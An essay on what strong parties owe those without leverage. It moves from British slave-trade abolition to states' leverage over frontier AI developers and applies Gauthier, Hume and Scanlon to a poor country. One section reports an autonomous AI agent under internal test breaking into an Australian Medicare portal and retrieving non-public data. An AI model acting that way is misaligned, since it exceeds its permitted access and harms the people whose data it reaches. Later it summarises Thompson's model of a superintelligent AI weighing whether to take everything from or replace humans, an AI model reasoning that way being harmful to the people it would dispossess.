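Strategic explanations are more convincing for Parliament's 1807 decision to abolish the slave trade. Blackburn's *Gunboat Abolitionism* presents abolition as a goal that part of the British elite adopted after losing the American colonies. Victory at Trafalgar in 1805 had removed the threat of invasion, and Parliament knew that the United States was likely to ban slave imports in 1808 and did not want it to get the moral credit. Defenders of slavery had long claimed that Britain's naval strength depended on the slave system. Petley (2015) argues that Trafalgar and the revolution in Haiti helped neutralise this claim. Enslaved people were also not always powerless, since those in Haiti had defeated Napoleon's army and founded a state.

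These points help explain why Parliament acted when it did, but they explain much less about the next sixty years, when the costs were plain and Britain could have kept its moral credit simply by staying out of the trade. In *The Long Campaign* (2025), Yi Jie Gwee and Hui Ren Tan examined how members of Parliament voted when critics repeatedly tried to end the naval patrols against the trade. According to Marginal Revolution's summary of their findings, members supported the patrols mainly because they opposed the slave trade on principle, even though the patrols brought Britain no direct economic benefit and reduced the trade only modestly.

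Kaufmann and Pape give more weight to party politics. The core of the movement was Dissenters, Protestants outside the Church of England. After the electoral reform of 1832 they made up about 21 per cent of voters and often held the balance between the two main parties, so a government that neglected the campaign risked losing office. *Myths and lessons of liberal intervention* (2012) adds the personal commitment of the foreign secretary, Lord Palmerston, and the fear that Britain would lose prestige by giving up. On this account, the descriptive claim holds for the government, which responded to pressure from voters, but not for the voters themselves, who used their leverage to help people who had none.

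The voters' motives were partly self-interested too. Kaufmann and Pape argue that Dissenters saw slavery as part of the same corruption as the aristocracy and the established Church, which kept them out of universities and public office. Ending slavery abroad was one part of their effort to reform England. Many also believed that God would punish the whole nation for slavery. James Stephen, a leading abolitionist, suggested in 1807 that Britain was suffering war and the danger of revolution because of what it had done in Africa and the West Indies.

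These abolitionists expected God to punish slavery because they already believed it was wrong. Their fear of that punishment could be seen as a fear of retaliation, and it may have made them willing to give up more, but it can't be the source of their belief. Some supporters of abolition did not mention punishment at all. In 1789, 769 cutlers from Sheffield told Parliament that they expected to lose exports to Africa but wanted the slave trade abolished anyway because it was inhumane.

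During its campaign against the slave trade, Britain paid to protect people who could do nothing for it, but it still respected other states' legal rights roughly in proportion to their strength. The United States and France refused to let the Royal Navy search their ships. Britain mostly put up with this, and in 1845 it agreed to suspend an earlier search agreement with France. Portugal and Brazil were weaker, and Parliament authorised the navy to seize Portuguese slave ships in 1839 and Brazilian ones in 1845 without those countries' consent.

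The campaign refutes the strict descriptive claim, but Kaufmann and Pape know of no other case that clearly meets their definition. They suspect that concern for foreigners is almost never enough on its own to make a society accept such losses, and that the best chance comes when a movement for reform at home takes up the foreigners' cause. The villagers may well find no such movement in the mining town.

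### Why concern widens when people feel safe

In *The Evolution of Moral Progress* (2018), Allen Buchanan and Russell Powell tried to explain how people come to care about outsiders. They start from a common evolutionary account on which morality developed because it helped groups cooperate internally and compete with other groups. That would explain loyalty to one's own group and suspicion of others, but it does not easily explain why many people now think that foreigners, disabled people and animals have moral standing regardless of whether they can harm or help anyone. Buchanan and Powell call a morality that includes them "inclusivist".

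They argue that evolution made people's attitude to outsiders depend on conditions. Some water fleas grow protective spines only if they detect predators in the water. Human beings similarly become hostile to outsiders when they perceive signs of dangers such as infectious disease, violent attack or fierce competition for scarce goods. In the harsh conditions of early human life, these signs would often have been accurate. Where medicine, prosperity and reliable institutions have reduced the dangers, people can more safely extend their concern to outsiders.

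This theory reverses part of the descriptive claim. Leverage can make people careful with outsiders, but they show less concern for outsiders who seem threatening. The animals in Piazza's studies, the rise in offers to Handgraaf's powerless recipients, and some of the history of abolition all fit this pattern. The House of Commons passed bills against the slave trade in 1792 and 1793, but the French Revolution and the war that followed frightened conservatives into resisting all reform. In Blackburn's account, the slave revolt in Saint-Domingue, the colony that became Haiti, also set abolition back at first. Parliament ended the trade only after Trafalgar had made Britain safe from invasion.

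Other history seems to fit Buchanan and Powell's theory less well. Philip Klinkner and Rogers Smith argued in *The Unsteady March* (1999) that Black Americans made their main advances during and after large wars, when the country needed them as soldiers and workers and its enemies could point to its racism. In this case, danger widened the circle of moral concern. Buchanan and Powell can reply that Black Americans had leverage because they could withhold something the government badly needed, so the case doesn't show how people treat outsiders who have nothing to withhold. The reply is reasonable, but it means that danger can have opposite effects on different groups, and anyone using the theory would have to work out in advance which effect to expect.

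The theory also depends on what people *believe* threatens them. Nazi propaganda portrayed Jews as a deadly conspiracy and as carriers of disease, though Jews had no power to stop what Germany did to them. People fear a group in this position, but the group cannot protect itself by threatening to retaliate. Buchanan and Powell conclude that moral progress is fragile, because politicians can undo it by frightening people.

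Even if they are right, inclusivist morality could still be a real obligation. A strict contractarian might deny this because people adopt it when it demands little of them and drop it when they are frightened. But frightened people also judge risks badly and repay fewer debts, and nobody concludes that the risks and debts have changed. A contractualist who used the theory to claim that safe people see moral truth more clearly would also need a further argument, because safe people might just be more easily moved.

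Findings like these can still affect the moral argument if they show that a demand is impossible for people to meet. Few people think anyone is obliged to do the impossible, so the villagers' claim would be hard to defend if people were incapable of restraint towards those who can't retaliate. The dictators who shared and the cutlers who were prepared to lose their exports make such an incapacity seem unlikely. The evidence also matters to anyone who already thinks the miners owe the village its river and wants them to act on it. Buchanan and Powell's theory suggests that it may help to make the miners less afraid for their livelihoods, for example by spreading the cost of the pond over many years.

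## Which states have leverage over frontier AI developers

Frontier AI developers are the few companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI systems. Three of them, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, are American. Most of the world's governments are therefore outsiders when these companies and the US government decide who may use the systems and how carefully to test them. Before asking what anyone owes these governments, it helps to know how able they are to retaliate.

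A state can have leverage over a developer without having any over the developer's home government. Suppose a country buys 50 million dollars' worth of AI services a year from an American company. The company will want to keep the country happy because it could stop buying. But if US law forbids the company to serve that country, the lost sales help the country only if the company lobbies the US government to change the law.

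### The access order of June 2026

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic launched Mythos 5, a model unusually good at finding flaws in software, and Fable 5, a public version with extra safeguards. Anthropic gave Mythos 5 only to selected users. According to Clubic's *L'Europe a besoin de l'IA américaine... et c'est justement le problème*, about 150 organisations in more than fifteen countries, including France, Germany, Japan, India and Australia, had been using Mythos to check infrastructure such as power and water systems.

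On 12 June, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to two of its models for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States. The order covered Anthropic's own foreign employees, according to the company's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it shut both models down for everyone.

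An official told Axios (*Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI*) that another company claimed to have bypassed the model's safeguards, and that the government had already tried and failed to persuade Anthropic to delay the release. *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* (Gold, 2026) identifies the company as Amazon. Anthropic replied that the demonstration it had seen found only a few minor, known flaws, and that other companies' public models could find them too.

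Anthropic's representatives went to Washington that weekend. *Anthropic in talks with Trump administration to reverse AI model restrictions* (Avcioglu, 2026) lists the participants in the talks as Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, the national cyber director, and two senior people from Anthropic, with no foreign government among them.

Allied governments raised the matter at the G7 summit in France, which opened on 15 June. Republic World's *G7 Leaders Discuss ‘Trusted Partners’ Access to Cutting-Edge US AI Models* reports that several delegations spoke to Lutnick about it around the opening dinner. They discussed letting "trusted partners", which could be countries or companies, use the most advanced models. President Macron of France warned that American AI companies would themselves suffer if the US government could switch off access overnight, and India's prime minister, Narendra Modi,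 was also worried. The summit ended without an agreement.

Britain asked for an exemption of its own. Stan (2026), in *Trump rejects UK plea for Anthropic AI ban exemption*, reports that the answer was "zero chance". Britain's AI Security Institute had helped test Fable's safeguards before the launch, but the testing was finished, so Britain could no longer withhold it.

In late June, the government let Anthropic restore Mythos to about 100 American organisations. On 30 June it lifted the controls altogether, and Anthropic began restoring access the next day. According to Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026), Lutnick wrote in his letter that the controls were lifted because Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks in the models and deal with them. Allied complaints may have helped in private, but Lutnick's public explanation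 mentioned only his department's work with Anthropic.

African governments were even less involved than Britain, whose request someone in Washington at least heard before refusing it. Yasmine Abdillahi, writing for the Atlantic Council, says they learned of the order from the news the following Monday, like everyone else. She points out that the order was not aimed at Africa and that few institutions anywhere yet relied on such new models. But she worries that one government could cut off the rest of the world without warning or appeal.

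### Chip-making inputs

The United States also depends on other countries for AI. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) lists what Europe, Japan and South Korea supply to the American technology industry, including silicon wafers, high-bandwidth memory and the lithography machines that print circuits on chips. Only one company, the Dutch firm ASML, makes the machines needed for the most advanced chips. If these countries stopped deliveries, they would hurt every American developer, and the US government could not ignore it.

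One example of such a threat came in 2019, when Japan tightened controls on exports to South Korea of three chemicals used to make chips and displays. The two countries were in a dispute over compensation for wartime forced labour, but Japan said its reason was security. The threat alarmed South Korea and gave it a reason to protect itself against similar threats. South Korean companies found other suppliers and began making more of the materials at home, and Japan eased the controls in 2023.

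Withholding these inputs also takes effect slowly. The US government cut off Fable in an evening. If the Netherlands stopped exporting lithography machines, existing data centres would keep running, and American developers would be affected only when chip factories fell behind on later orders. The suppliers are also not entirely free to withhold exports. Brookings notes that US export rules apply to some chip-making equipment built abroad with American technology.

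### Energy and sites

Developers need land and electricity for data centres, and Australia has plenty of both. The Standard's *OpenAI sorry for Australia hack, wants to rebuild trust* reports that OpenAI is helping to build a huge data centre on the edge of Sydney and is courting the country for more.

A host's leverage depends on how good the developer's alternatives are. If building a data centre in Australia would save a developer 30 million dollars a year compared with the next best country, Australia can demand concessions worth up to 30 million a year. If it asks for more, the developer will go elsewhere, even if the data centre would be worth a billion. Australia gains leverage once the data centre is built, because the developer can't move it.

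Hosting a data centre does not give a country control of the AI that runs in it. US export controls generally apply to the technology and the company wherever the servers are. The Atlantic Council article warns African governments of this, since some hope to protect themselves by requiring local data centres. An Australian government could cut the power to a data centre in Sydney, but it couldn't make an American company serve Australians in defiance of an American order.

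### Markets and regulation

A state can also set conditions for doing business with its people. At the end of March 2023, Italy's data-protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' personal data, and OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy. It restored the service four weeks later, after telling users more about how it used their data, giving them a way to object, and adding an age check. Italy did not need anything from the US government, because OpenAI could make these changes itself.

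Regulation gives the most leverage to states with large markets. A company that earns 2 million a year in a country and would have to spend 3 million to obey its laws will leave, unless it expects larger countries to copy those laws. Brookings acknowledges that the European Union has changed how large American technology companies behave, but calls regulation without independent capability "dependence management". A regulator can forbid a company to sell an unsafe model, but it can't order the company to sell a model that the US government has told it to withhold.

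### Switching to other models

Developers have a harder time mistreating customers who can switch to another supplier. A week after the June order, The News International's *Why did Trump just cut allied nations off from Anthropic AI?* (2026) reported that French and German intelligence agencies were working with European companies. Governments can also use open-weight models, which anyone can download and run on their own computers, and near-frontier Chinese ones cost very little.

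Switching to another model protects a country less the further the alternatives lag behind. If an open model does 90 per cent of what a country needs, the country loses the other 10 per cent when it loses the best American model. It may lose much more if only the best model can find the flaws that attackers are about to exploit in its banks. Switching also protects the customer more than it punishes the developer. A small country that downloads a Chinese model is safer from an American order, but Anthropic will hardly notice the lost revenue. The country may only have exchanged one dependence for another, since, as Abdillahi notes, Chinese models come with content controls that serve the Chinese state.

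She cites an encouraging precedent from the 1990s, when the US government treated strong encryption as a munition, so American companies sold weakened versions abroad or left foreign markets. The policy collapsed because open-source alternatives made it hard to enforce, European governments acted together, and American companies were losing business. Macron described this last mechanism at the G7, in which a developer's losses become a problem for its government. But open alternatives may not catch up as easily this time, because training a frontier model takes billions of dollars' worth of chips, while writing encryption software takes a few good programmers.

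### The threat of sabotage

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang described a much harsher form of leverage in *Superintelligence Strategy* (March 2025). They argued that a state that saw a rival close to building AI powerful enough to dominate it would sabotage the rival's project, covertly or, if necessary, by open attack. If every major power expected this, none would try to race ahead. They called this deterrence "mutual assured AI malfunction", after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

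This would make even the strongest developer vulnerable, but only to states that can do serious damage and survive the response. In the earlier bargaining formula, a small country's loss *k* from attacking an American data centre would be enormous, so its threat would give it no leverage. Most experts attribute the best-known precedent, the Stuxnet computer worm, to two powerful states, the United States and Israel. The worm damaged Iranian uranium centrifuges around 2010 and delayed Iran's nuclear programme without ending it.

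This kind of deterrence also requires each side to judge how close the other is to the danger point, and a mistake could start a war. Even if the threat succeeded, it would only stop a project. A country that wanted a share of AI's benefits, or a say in how companies test it, would need something else to bargain with.

### What Australia obtained

On 19 June 2026, Australian time, an autonomous AI agent that OpenAI was testing internally broke into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, while researching medical spending. It retrieved public and non-public data. OpenAI said it found no evidence that the agent had reached patients' records.

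Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what happened next from documents the government released in November. OpenAI had recorded the breach internally by 12 August. On 10 September it emailed an address that the agency responsible for Medicare uses for public security tips. Staff first saw the email almost 36 hours later, and the prime minister's office heard about it nine days after OpenAI sent it.

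On 6 October, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised before a parliamentary inquiry in Sydney. "Our response here was not good enough," he said, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches*. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had declined to attend. Kwon promised to notify victims immediately in future. KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’* reports that, the week before, OpenAI had told the state of New South Wales about another hack within 48 hours. Kwon also said the company would support a law requiring such reports.

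The government went further in November. It announced mandatory AI breach reporting and a regulator able to impose significant penalties, and it plans to introduce the legislation in 2027, according to Reuters' *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*. It will also consider changing the criminal law. These measures do not punish OpenAI for what happened in June. *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*, from the news aggregator HeadTopics, says the company was not expected to face any consequences and that the federal police had not opened an investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime.

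Australia had several kinds of leverage over OpenAI. The company wanted sites for data centres, and AI developers wanted Australia to relax its copyright law so that they could train models on Australian books and music. The government had refused to change the law. OpenAI therefore had good reason to repair the relationship, though this doesn't prove that it apologised because of Australia's leverage. It had disclosed the breach before any law required it to, and an apology requires little of a company. A better test would be how OpenAI treated a country after a similar breach if that country had no large market and no sites or copyrighted works that the company wanted.

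In June, Australian organisations using Mythos lost access along with everyone else. Australia's sites and copyrights were as valuable to the developers then as in October, but only the US government could lift the June order, whereas OpenAI could decide for itself in October to apologise and report faster.

### Whether middle powers can build leverage together

Australia, Britain, Japan and similar countries are middle powers, states with economic or diplomatic weight that do not lead in frontier AI. Many analysts want them to combine their strengths. Doing so could give them more leverage because a buyer's alternatives limit what any single supplier can demand. Suppose three countries make a component that is worth 100 to an American buyer. If one of them stops selling, the buyer pays an extra 5 to get more from the other two. If all three stop, the buyer loses the full 100. Their joint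 threat is therefore nearly seven times as large as their three separate threats, which add up to 15.

It also gives each of them a reason to break with the others. The United States could offer one country guaranteed access to the best models in return for continuing to sell, and the other two would have little leverage left. The idea of "trusted partners" at the G7 could easily have worked this way, and Britain asked for an exemption for itself alone.

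*How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race* (Winter-Levy et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment analysis, argues that the best strategy for middle powers depends on how fast AI improves and how large the gap is between the best systems and cheap alternatives. If progress is fast and the gap is large, the US government would have strong reasons to restrict access, and most countries would have no comparable alternative. The paper recommends that middle powers find chokepoints, positions in the supply chain that the United States can't easily do without. It argues that these are useful in almost any future, and most useful in the ones that would be worst for middle powers.

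Brookings also wants more bargaining power but disagrees about how to use these positions. It says countries should not use them to apply pressure, because that would invite the confrontation they are trying to avoid. The US government could respond by restricting sales of advanced chips or by using its security alliances to discourage members. Brookings considers mutual dependence reason enough for restraint. It may be right that suppliers should not say aloud that they might stop supplying. But their position restrains the US government only if it believes they might one day stop, so suppliers that really ruled this out would have no leverage.

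It proposes that middle powers develop AI for factories, hospitals, power grids and railways, where they already have good engineers and useful data, and where governments may refuse to depend on a foreign operator even if it is cheaper. Public bodies in several countries would commit to buying these systems. This would reduce what the members could lose if the events of June were repeated, whether or not it gave them anything to threaten with.

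Funding is a serious problem. Brookings estimates that the effort would need several hundred billion dollars, while the most plausible European and national funds amount to tens of billions. Five American companies may spend more than $700 billion in 2026 alone. Japan's most promising project, Noetra, will run on about 27,500 chips from the American company Nvidia, so it would also be exposed to a US order. Politics may be a bigger obstacle. Brookings describes a draft letter from the US State Department saying that members of Pax Silica, an American-led alliance on AI supply chains, may not also join "duplicative initiatives" whose expectations conflict with those of the alliance. It is not publicly known whether the department sent the letter, but the EU, Japan and South Korea are all members.

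The suppliers' leverage may also be temporary. Tom Davidson of the research organisation Forethought argued in *Could One Country Outgrow the Rest of the World?* (2025) that advanced AI might let a leading country's economy grow faster the larger it became, so that its share of world output kept rising. If AI could also design and build substitutes for Dutch machines and Korean memory, the suppliers would lose their leverage just when they most needed it. The Carnegie argument therefore depends on chokepoints lasting into the period of fast progress. They probably would for some years, since factories take time to build even with the necessary knowledge, and middle powers would have to win lasting commitments during those years.

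### States with almost no leverage

Many states have no chokepoint to offer a coalition. According to the Atlantic Council article, African institutions differ from European ones, which also depend on American AI, in having limited capital, little domestic research, and almost no AI infrastructure to bargain with. A small, poor country in this position buys too little for a developer to mind losing its business. It may have sunlight and land, but so do many countries with more reliable electricity. Its regulators also have little to threaten a company with if it has no staff or property there.

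A poor country can still have leverage. The Democratic Republic of Congo mines most of the world's cobalt, which gives it power over the battery industry, and in February 2025 it suspended exports to raise the price. But suspending exports could affect AI developers only indirectly, so it would be a poorly targeted way to win access to a model or compensation for a breach.

Abdillahi wants African governments to negotiate as a bloc, through the African Union or regional bodies. Fifty countries that are each worth $2 million a year to a developer are together worth $100 million, which is enough to get a meeting. She presents this as the remedy that could work quickly, though not necessarily the most powerful one, since shared computing infrastructure might take five to ten years to build. The bloc would have more influence on the companies than on the US government, which could accept a developer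 losing $100 million in revenue without much difficulty.

Weak states can still benefit from bargains that others make. When European pressure helped end the encryption controls of the 1990s, the EU secured better terms for its own members first, and African countries gained later, though they had no part in the negotiations. But in 2026, Anthropic restored Fable to African users at the same time as everyone else, under a settlement it had reached with the US government.

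## What the accounts imply for states with no leverage over AI developers

Suppose a poor country of two million people supplies nothing that a frontier AI developer needs. It also buys very little. Rediff's *World Bank* (2026), a summary of the World Bank's latest World Development Report, reports that almost a quarter of internet users in high-income countries had taken up ChatGPT by April 2025, compared with 0.7 per cent in low-income ones. If half a million people in this country use the internet, the low-income rate gives 3,500 ChatGPT users. Even if every one paid $20 a month, the developer would earn only $840,000 a year there.

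The country still bears some of the risk. The developer trained its model to refuse to help with fraud, but the safeguards work badly in the national language, and criminals abroad use the model to trick people there out of $10 million a year. Keeping the safeguards working in that language would cost the developer $1 million a year.

The example is invented but plausible. Models perform much worse in African languages and Caribbean creoles, says Vukosi Marivate, a member of the UN's scientific panel on AI, according to Berliner Zeitung's *„Größter Machttransfer in der Geschichte der Menschheit“*. Poor countries also have few specialists who can respond when something goes wrong. Mediafax's *„Omenirea trebuie să păstreze controlul asupra propriei lumi”* cites a UN official as saying that high-income countries have about 500 incident-response teams and low-income countries have six.

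The government could ban the model, but that would cost the developer at most $840,000, which is less than the repair, and it wouldn't stop criminals who live elsewhere. Hume, Gauthier and Scanlon did not write about AI companies, so applying their theories to such a country takes some interpretation.

### What Gauthier's theory gives the country

Gauthier's constrained maximiser keeps agreements from which she expects to gain. By this standard, the developer can honour every subscription it sells in the country and still not repair the safeguards, because no subscriber has paid it to do so.

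Gauthier's proviso, which bans bettering oneself by worsening others' situation, looks more promising, since the model makes the country worse off than it would be if the developer did not exist. But Gauthier applied the proviso only where people have a prospect of cooperating. Its exception also lets the developer refuse anything that would leave it worse off than if the country did not exist. Without the country, the developer would lose at most $840,000 in sales and would have no repair to pay for. The country therefore has a claim only if the proviso applies without that exception, and applies even to people with no prospect of cooperating.

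The country could still offer to pay for the repair, which would cost the developer $1 million and gain the country $10 million. If they bargain from the position in which the developer does nothing, each could gain at most $9 million, and Gauthier's rule sets the price halfway between the cost and the benefit, at $5.5 million. The country would then pay more than five times the cost of the repair to a company that had exposed its people to fraud. It also might not have the money. Grigorian (2026), in *Developing Countries Can’t Afford to Buy Their Way Into the AI Race*, notes that high public debt leaves many such governments little room to spend on AI.

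The country has texts and recordings in its own language, which a developer might want. Jamaica's technology minister, Andrew Wheatley, has called his region's data "an intrinsic asset", according to Jamaica Information Service's *Caribbean Countries Encouraged to Pursue Coordinated Approach to Governance of AI* (2026). Under Gauthier's theory, though, an asset gives people a claim only if others need their help to get it. A developer can copy a newspaper archive from the internet without the country's help. Hospital records that the government keeps offline would be worth more in a bargain.

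### Alliances, votes and harms that spread

A defender of the hidden-leverage reply would say that weak states can band together. Wheatley argues that one position from CARICOM, the Caribbean Community, has much more influence than 15 states speaking separately. Banding together increases states' leverage over a common problem, but it doesn't help much when each new member brings its own costs. Fifteen countries like the one in the example would together be worth up to $12.6 million a year to the developer. If they share a language, a $1 million repair protects them all, and a joint threat to ban the model could easily succeed. But if each has its own language, the repairs cost $15 million, and the developer would rather lose all fifteen as customers.

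Poor countries also have votes in international bodies. In September 2026, 128 delegations spoke about AI in the annual debate at the UN, compared with five in the debate four years earlier, according to The Straits Times' *At UN, developing nations call for bigger say in shaping AI future* (2026). But a UN majority can't make an American company do anything unless the US government agrees to enforce the decision. "We totally reject global governance of AI", the head of the US delegation said at a summit in Delhi that February. Free Malaysia Today's *Global summit calls for secure, trustworthy, robust AI* (2026) reports that the United States and 85 other countries signed the summit's closing statement, but its commitments were all voluntary. Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, thought that such wide support showed how little the statement required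 of AI companies.

On 23 November, at a summit in Barbados, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked governments to agree within a year on a framework for managing AI's risks, "backed by independent and credible oversight" (Arab News, *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year*). Berliner Zeitung found no evidence that Washington or Beijing had promised to take part. President Macron suggested pressuring developers directly by letting them into a market only if they accept a set of security principles (dpa-AFX, *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global AI Safety Framework*). European countries could do this because developers want their customers. A poor country would get whatever protection the Europeans decided to demand, which might not cover its language.

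Harm to weak states can also spread to strong ones. Leicht warns in *The Awareness Gap* that countries left behind by AI may turn to China for infrastructure, try to obstruct AI progress, or suffer an economic collapse that leads to mass migration and aggression. He compares them to Rome's eastern provinces, whose ruin in 376 caused little worry in the western capital until it ran short of their goods and recruits.

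Leicht writes about middle powers, and only part of his argument applies to a poor country. Such a country has no chip machinery to withhold and could not sabotage a data centre, but it could accept Chinese help, and its people could emigrate. Concern about these effects gives the strong a reason to prevent a collapse, but a yearly loss of $10 million will not cause one. If the criminals started using the same tricks on Americans, the developer would have good reason to stop them, but it could do that by improving only the English safeguards.

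These kinds of leverage would probably weaken at different rates if AI made the developer's home country less dependent on others. Foreign customers would matter less as the home economy outgrew the rest of the world. Votes at the UN would also matter less, because a government that needs fewer partners has less to fear from isolation. In *The Intelligence Curse*, Drago and Laine (2025) expect rich countries to admit fewer immigrants once AI can do the jobs that immigrants are now admitted to fill. Harms that spread might last longest as a source of leverage, since malware and disease can reach a country that needs nothing from abroad. A country that ran its banks and power grid on AI might even be easier to hurt. But it could protect itself by closing its borders and cutting network connections, which would leave the poor country more isolated.

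### Not knowing who will lead

Under the insurance argument, the strong have a selfish reason to protect the weak if they expect to be weak themselves at some point. They might expect this because nobody knows which countries and companies will end up with the most powerful AI.

Suppose two countries are competing for the lead. The one that falls behind would lose 50 through the leader's carelessness, and the leader could prevent this by spending 10. A competitor whose chance of leading is *p* gains on average from a rule requiring the leader to take care if

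50(1 − *p*) > 10*p*, or *p* < 5/6

Even a country that thought itself 80 per cent likely to win should therefore accept the rule. In The Intelligence Curse, Drago and Laine expect AI to improve gradually and several powers to emerge instead of one. If they are right, uncertainty about who will win may last long enough for competitors to agree on such a rule.

But the poor country is not one of the competitors. According to Rediff, the World Bank does not expect most developing countries to be able to build frontier models any time soon. Suppose that protecting these countries too would raise the leader's loss from 10 to 15. A competitor with an even chance of leading would gain 20 on average from a rule that protects only competitors, and 17.5 from one that protects everyone. Because everyone can tell in advance which countries will not lead, the competitor would prefer the first rule, just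 as the ninety in Vanderschraaf's community would prefer to exclude the ten who can never produce.

Even the competitors would have trouble keeping their agreement. The winner would no longer need its protection and could safely break it, unless the others had made it binding while they could still threaten to withdraw.

### The intelligence curse

A second reason comes from Drago and Laine's main argument that even in the leading countries, most people could lose their leverage. They think governments and companies look after ordinary people because those people produce taxes and profits and can threaten those in power by voting or rebelling. AI that could do all human work would remove the economic reason. They also expect better surveillance and cheap autonomous drones to make rebellion hopeless.

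Drago and Laine call this the intelligence curse, after the resource curse, in which governments that live on oil revenue neglect the people whose taxes they don't need. The historical evidence is mixed. Drago and Laine quote a comparison by Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog of Oman and Equatorial Guinea, which had similar resource income per person. Between 1971 and 2010, child deaths in Oman fell from 159 to 9 per thousand births, while infant deaths in Equatorial Guinea fell only from 263 to 109. Oman's rulers evidently spent money on people whose taxes they didn't need. Eibl and Hertog argue that rulers like Oman's did this because they feared revolt, so in their view the people did have leverage. Norway, which was already a stable democracy when it found oil, is a more hopeful example.

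If the forecast is correct, a voter in California has a selfish reason to support a rule that protects people whether or not anyone needs them, since she may soon be someone nobody needs. She might even feel the change first. The World Bank report estimates that generative AI could automate 14.2 per cent of jobs in high-income countries and 4.5 per cent in low- and middle-income ones.

Drago and Laine do not draw this conclusion. They want people to keep their leverage, through AI that makes human workers more productive instead of replacing them, and through wider control of the technology. This would help workers in rich countries stay useful to the powerful, but would do much less for a country that the powerful already have little use for.

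The Californian also does not need to include foreigners in her rule. Norway's oil fund is worth more than $1.7 trillion, or over $300,000 for each Norwegian. Divided among the world's eight billion people, it would come to about $210 each. In Vanderschraaf's community, the others gained so little by excluding the ten that even mild sympathy could outweigh the gain. But a voter who hoped to live on a share of her country's AI income would gain a great deal by limiting the shares to citizens.

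She could reply that letting the strong decide who counts is dangerous, because they might later narrow the rule again and exclude her. That gives her some reason to prefer a universal rule, especially one that only forbids harm and so requires little of her. But the people who control the AI would have to keep this rule, and they lack her reason to keep it because they don't expect to become powerless, so she would need to make it law while her vote still mattered. She could also use her vote to help foreigners, as Britain's Dissenters did against the slave trade, though the Dissenters were not trying to protect themselves from being enslaved.

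### Why a far stronger party might not take everything

Insurance does not restrain a party that is certain to stay strong. Thompson (2025), in *Some economics of artificial super intelligence*, argues that even such a party may have reason to hold back. He imagines an AI that is far more powerful than humans, cares nothing for them, and wants the zinc they produce. He then asks when it would stop short of taking everything.

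People can restrain it if they can afford to punish theft, or if they can flee to a rival AI that takes less. Thompson then removes both protections. If the AI takes everything, it gets an amount *S* in the first year but only *s* in each later year, because people produce less when they can't keep any of it. If it takes a moderate share instead, it gets *T* every year. Let δ be what a unit of zinc next year is worth to it today, as a fraction between 0 and 1. Moderation pays if

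*T*/(1 − δ) ≥ *S* + δ*s*/(1 − δ), or δ(*S* − *s*) ≥ *S* − *T*

If *S* is 100, *T* is 40 and *s* is 10, the AI does better by holding back whenever δ is at least two thirds. Thompson expects a powerful AI to be this patient because it has no natural lifespan, so nearly all of its existence lies ahead of it.

The argument is about a superintelligent AI, but the algebra applies equally to a government or company that is much stronger than another country. Poverty alone does not remove the protection, because if *S*, *T* and *s* were all a hundred times smaller, the required δ would still be only two thirds.

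The protection disappears if the strong party can do without the people. Thompson argues that an AI could leave simple work to humans even if it could do that work better, because it would have more valuable things to do. But the humans also take up land, water and electricity. If machines could use these to produce 50 a year, the AI would gain more by replacing the people than by taking 40 a year from them. A more patient AI would have a stronger reason to replace them, because it would give more weight to the extra 10 in future years. Athens likewise had no need to spare the Melians, because it had settlers to put in their place.

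Thompson's last case is an AI with only one chance to take anything. It cannot steal zinc that does not exist yet, so people can refuse to produce more than they need until it pays them in advance. It will pay if β ≥ *I*/*E*, where *E* is the value of trading with them, *I* is the value of ignoring them and doing something else, and β is how much it values goods that arrive later. If *I* is 8, β must be at least 0.8 when *E* is 10, and nearly 0.99 when *E* is 8.1. An AI that has little to gain from people will therefore tend to ignore them. A self-sufficient village might be content with that, but in the poor country the fraud would continue.

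In his conclusion, Thompson briefly considers an AI that wants nothing from people but harms them as a side effect. The poor country's relation to the developer is much closer to this case. He suggests that people could pay the AI to stop, and that the greater the harm, the more reason they have to find a way to pay. In the example, this is the bargain in which the country pays $5.5 million for a $1 million repair. Greater harm would make its people more desperate for a deal but leave them with less money to pay for it.

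Thompson predicts what a strong party will do and makes no claim about what the weak are owed. He counts even slavery as better than the worst outcome, since a patient owner would keep productive slaves fed and healthy. A country that wants to know whether the developer wrongs it by ignoring the fraud needs a theory of what the strong owe the weak.

### Restraint from harm, a say and a share

The poor country could make three demands of the developer: to stop exposing its people to fraud, to give them a say in decisions that affect them, and to share the benefits of AI. Hume's duties of humanity support the first fairly well. Anyone who pictured a family losing its savings would blame a company that could easily have prevented it. But the developer could also fulfill these duties by repaying the victims and leaving the model unfixed, without asking whether they would rather have it fixed.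 And an executive who never hears about the victims will feel no sympathy for them.

Duties of humanity also support some sharing. If a rich person must give what they can spare to people in need, a rich company should perhaps let the country's clinics use its model for free. On this view, the size of the gift depends on how much the clinics need it, and the country has no claim to a fair share of the company's profits.

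Contractualism gives the country a stronger claim to the repair. Suppose the developer passes on the $1 million cost to 100 million customers, at a cent each. Without the repair, 50,000 people lose $200 each. Any of them could reasonably reject a principle that let companies leave them exposed to save each customer a cent. Any internet user in the country could also reasonably reject it before the victims are known, because each then faces a one in ten chance of losing $200.

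Other risks are harder to judge. If the repair meant a six-month delay for a model that could save patients elsewhere from a fatal disease, those patients would have a much stronger objection than the customers who pay a cent. Contractualism might then allow the developer to release the model first and compensate the fraud victims. The computer scientist Stuart Russell said after the Delhi summit that countries should make binding commitments so that AI development does not impose "unacceptable risks" on their people. Scanlon's test offers a way to decide which risks are unacceptable without giving every country a veto.

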